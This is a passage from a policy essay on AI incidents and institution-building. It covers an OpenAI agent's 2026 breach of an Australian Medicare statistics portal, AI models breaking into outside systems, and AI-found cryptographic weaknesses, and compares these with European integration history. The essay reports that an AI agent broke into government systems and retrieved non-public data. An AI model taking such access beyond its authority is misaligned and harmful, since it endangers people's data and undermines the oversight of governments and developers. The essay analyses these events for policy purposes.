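Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

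OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it was sent.

Australia responded on its own, setting up a taskforce and commissioning PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which covers reporting duties, criminal law and cooperation with AI companies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that the government will also create a regulator and make AI companies report hacks. None of this was law yet. According to EconoTimes'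 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations only call for officials to consider a reporting duty and set no start date, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

This is what Schimmelfennig's argument would predict. The states on the migrants' route through the Balkans did not need the EU to build fences, and Australia does not need a treaty to regulate companies that sell there. A national duty would still not cover a breach by a developer with no business in Australia, and the Australian government would have to rely on that developer's own country to learn of it.

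The cryptographic weaknesses are a more interesting case because they could harm nearly everyone. On 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They withheld their methods, said that the public faced no immediate threat, and moved up their own deadline for adopting newer standards to the first half of 2027.

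Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery. So the United States shared the information internationally, but through an existing alliance and at its own discretion.

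Replacing weak cryptography may not require much more than that. Once a safer standard exists, each bank and ministry has its own reason to adopt it, and Moravcsik expects such problems to produce weak institutions. Controlling the models that find the weaknesses is different, because a country that held back could fall behind one that did not. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Such a request does not bind a laboratory in China. Most governments learned of this discovery only in December, so it is far too early to say that it will produce no international agreement.

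| Incident | National action | International action | Company action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, June | Australian review; regulator and reporting duty planned | None by a common body | OpenAI told Australia after nearly three months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models break into outside systems, summer | US completes voluntary tests of hacking ability | EU AI Office demands documents | Both hand over some documents voluntarily |
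| Cryptographic weaknesses, announced in December | US urges a faster switch to new standards | US briefs Britain | Methods withheld; own switch brought forward |

Only the EU AI Office used supranational powers, and it had acquired them before the incidents. Other governments had received general warnings. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The allies had agreed on the danger before any of them knew about the Medicare breach, but Australia still depended on OpenAI to report the breach.

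These incidents are a mild test of whether crises build institutions, because none caused losses close to those of the euro crisis. Governments might do far more after a disaster, but even a large one would not create the other conditions for building institutions. If an AI system shut down hospitals in thirty countries tomorrow, outside the EU no common body could order its developer to do anything, and each government's quickest response would be to block the system at home.

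Failing forward also requires a first institution that can fail. This is a reason to found an AI body even if everyone knows that it is too weak, provided that members come to depend on it. But *Failing Forward?* calls the economic results of building the euro this way catastrophic for people in many of the countries in crisis, and warns that constant emergencies erode support for the EU. The euro survived long enough for governments to correct some of its mistakes, but they might not get the chance to correct mistakes in a treaty on the most dangerous AI systems.

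### From proposal to working institution

European institutions have taken a fairly constant time to build. The table measures the time from the first official political proposal to the start of operations. For the Common Market, that is from the six foreign ministers' meeting at Messina in June 1955 to the treaty's entry into force. The last column applies Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026).

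| Institution | Proposed | Months to signed treaty or adopted law | Began work | Months in total | Growth in AI computing sold over such a period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | May 1950 | 11 | August 1952 | 27 | 8 times |
| Common Market | June 1955 | 22 | January 1958 | 31 | 11 times |
| Common bank supervision | June 2012 | 16 | November 2014 | 28 | 9 times |
| Recovery fund | May 2020 | 7 | June 2021 | 13 | 2.7 times |

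Measuring how long an institution takes to start work understates how long it takes to finish. The Common Market needed another ten years to complete its customs union, and the banking union is still unfinished.

The euro crisis apparently did not make governments build institutions faster. They took as long to set up a bank supervisor under threat of financial collapse as to found the Coal and Steel Community. The recovery fund took half the time, most likely because the Commission already existed. Governments can also act very quickly when they keep control. They agreed on the euro's first rescue fund in May 2010 and had it running by August, but it was a temporary private company that they guaranteed and that had no authority over them.

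On 23 November 2026 Guterres gave governments a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. A year can be enough to write a treaty. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community took about that long, and the first members of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed about a year after China proposed it. But the Coal and Steel Community was a small group with a powerful sponsor, and the World AI Cooperation Organization required very little of its members. A body with inspectors would take longer. If governments matched the Coal and Steel Community's pace, counting from Guterres's appeal, such a body would open in February 2029.

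AI models would have changed a great deal by then. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by more than 30 points in 27 months, about six times the margin by which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record in November 2026. Neither trend is certain to continue. Growth in sales of computing power has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which is still much faster than any treaty organisation has grown.

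A slow start matters less if the institution can update its own rules. A treaty that banned particular models would be out of date before it took effect, whereas one that let a technical body revise its tests every few months might stay current. But governments would have to delegate more authority at the outset, which they are reluctant to do.

### Preparing before the crisis

Governments can lay the legal groundwork for an institution before a crisis. The Maastricht Treaty included a clause that allowed them, if they all agreed, to give the European Central Bank tasks in supervising banks. In 2013, twenty years after the treaty took effect, they used the clause to create the common supervisor without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. Such a clause is easy to accept because each government can still veto its use.

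Governments acted faster on nuclear safety. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. By September governments had adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could harm other countries, and it took effect in October, six months after the accident. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such reporting the year before. The convention has no inspectors, but it addresses the problem that Australia had with OpenAI, and signatories of the Paris Call could draft an equivalent for AI now.

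Preparation can help against dangers it wasn't meant for. The US standards agency began looking for new cryptography in 2016 because it feared quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. When AI models found weaknesses in the older methods, the replacements were ready. The work had taken nearly eight years, and it didn't require agreement among rival powers.

The strongest argument against relying on preparation comes from failing forward. Europe's leaders often knew where the gaps were and left them open because closing them would have been controversial. Governments may also prepare for the wrong emergency, as they did when they gave the High Authority stronger powers for a coal shortage than for the surplus that came. And an emergency power is of little use if the states it would restrain must vote to approve its use, as the High Authority found in the coal crisis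 of 1959.

An AI treaty could avoid that vote by fixing the trigger in advance, for example by giving inspectors access whenever a model had broken into a foreign government's systems. States with leading developers would resist, since any of their own companies might be the first to set it off. They might more readily accept a duty to notify the affected country within three days. Under that rule, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach by mid-August, when OpenAI's security team had already recorded it.
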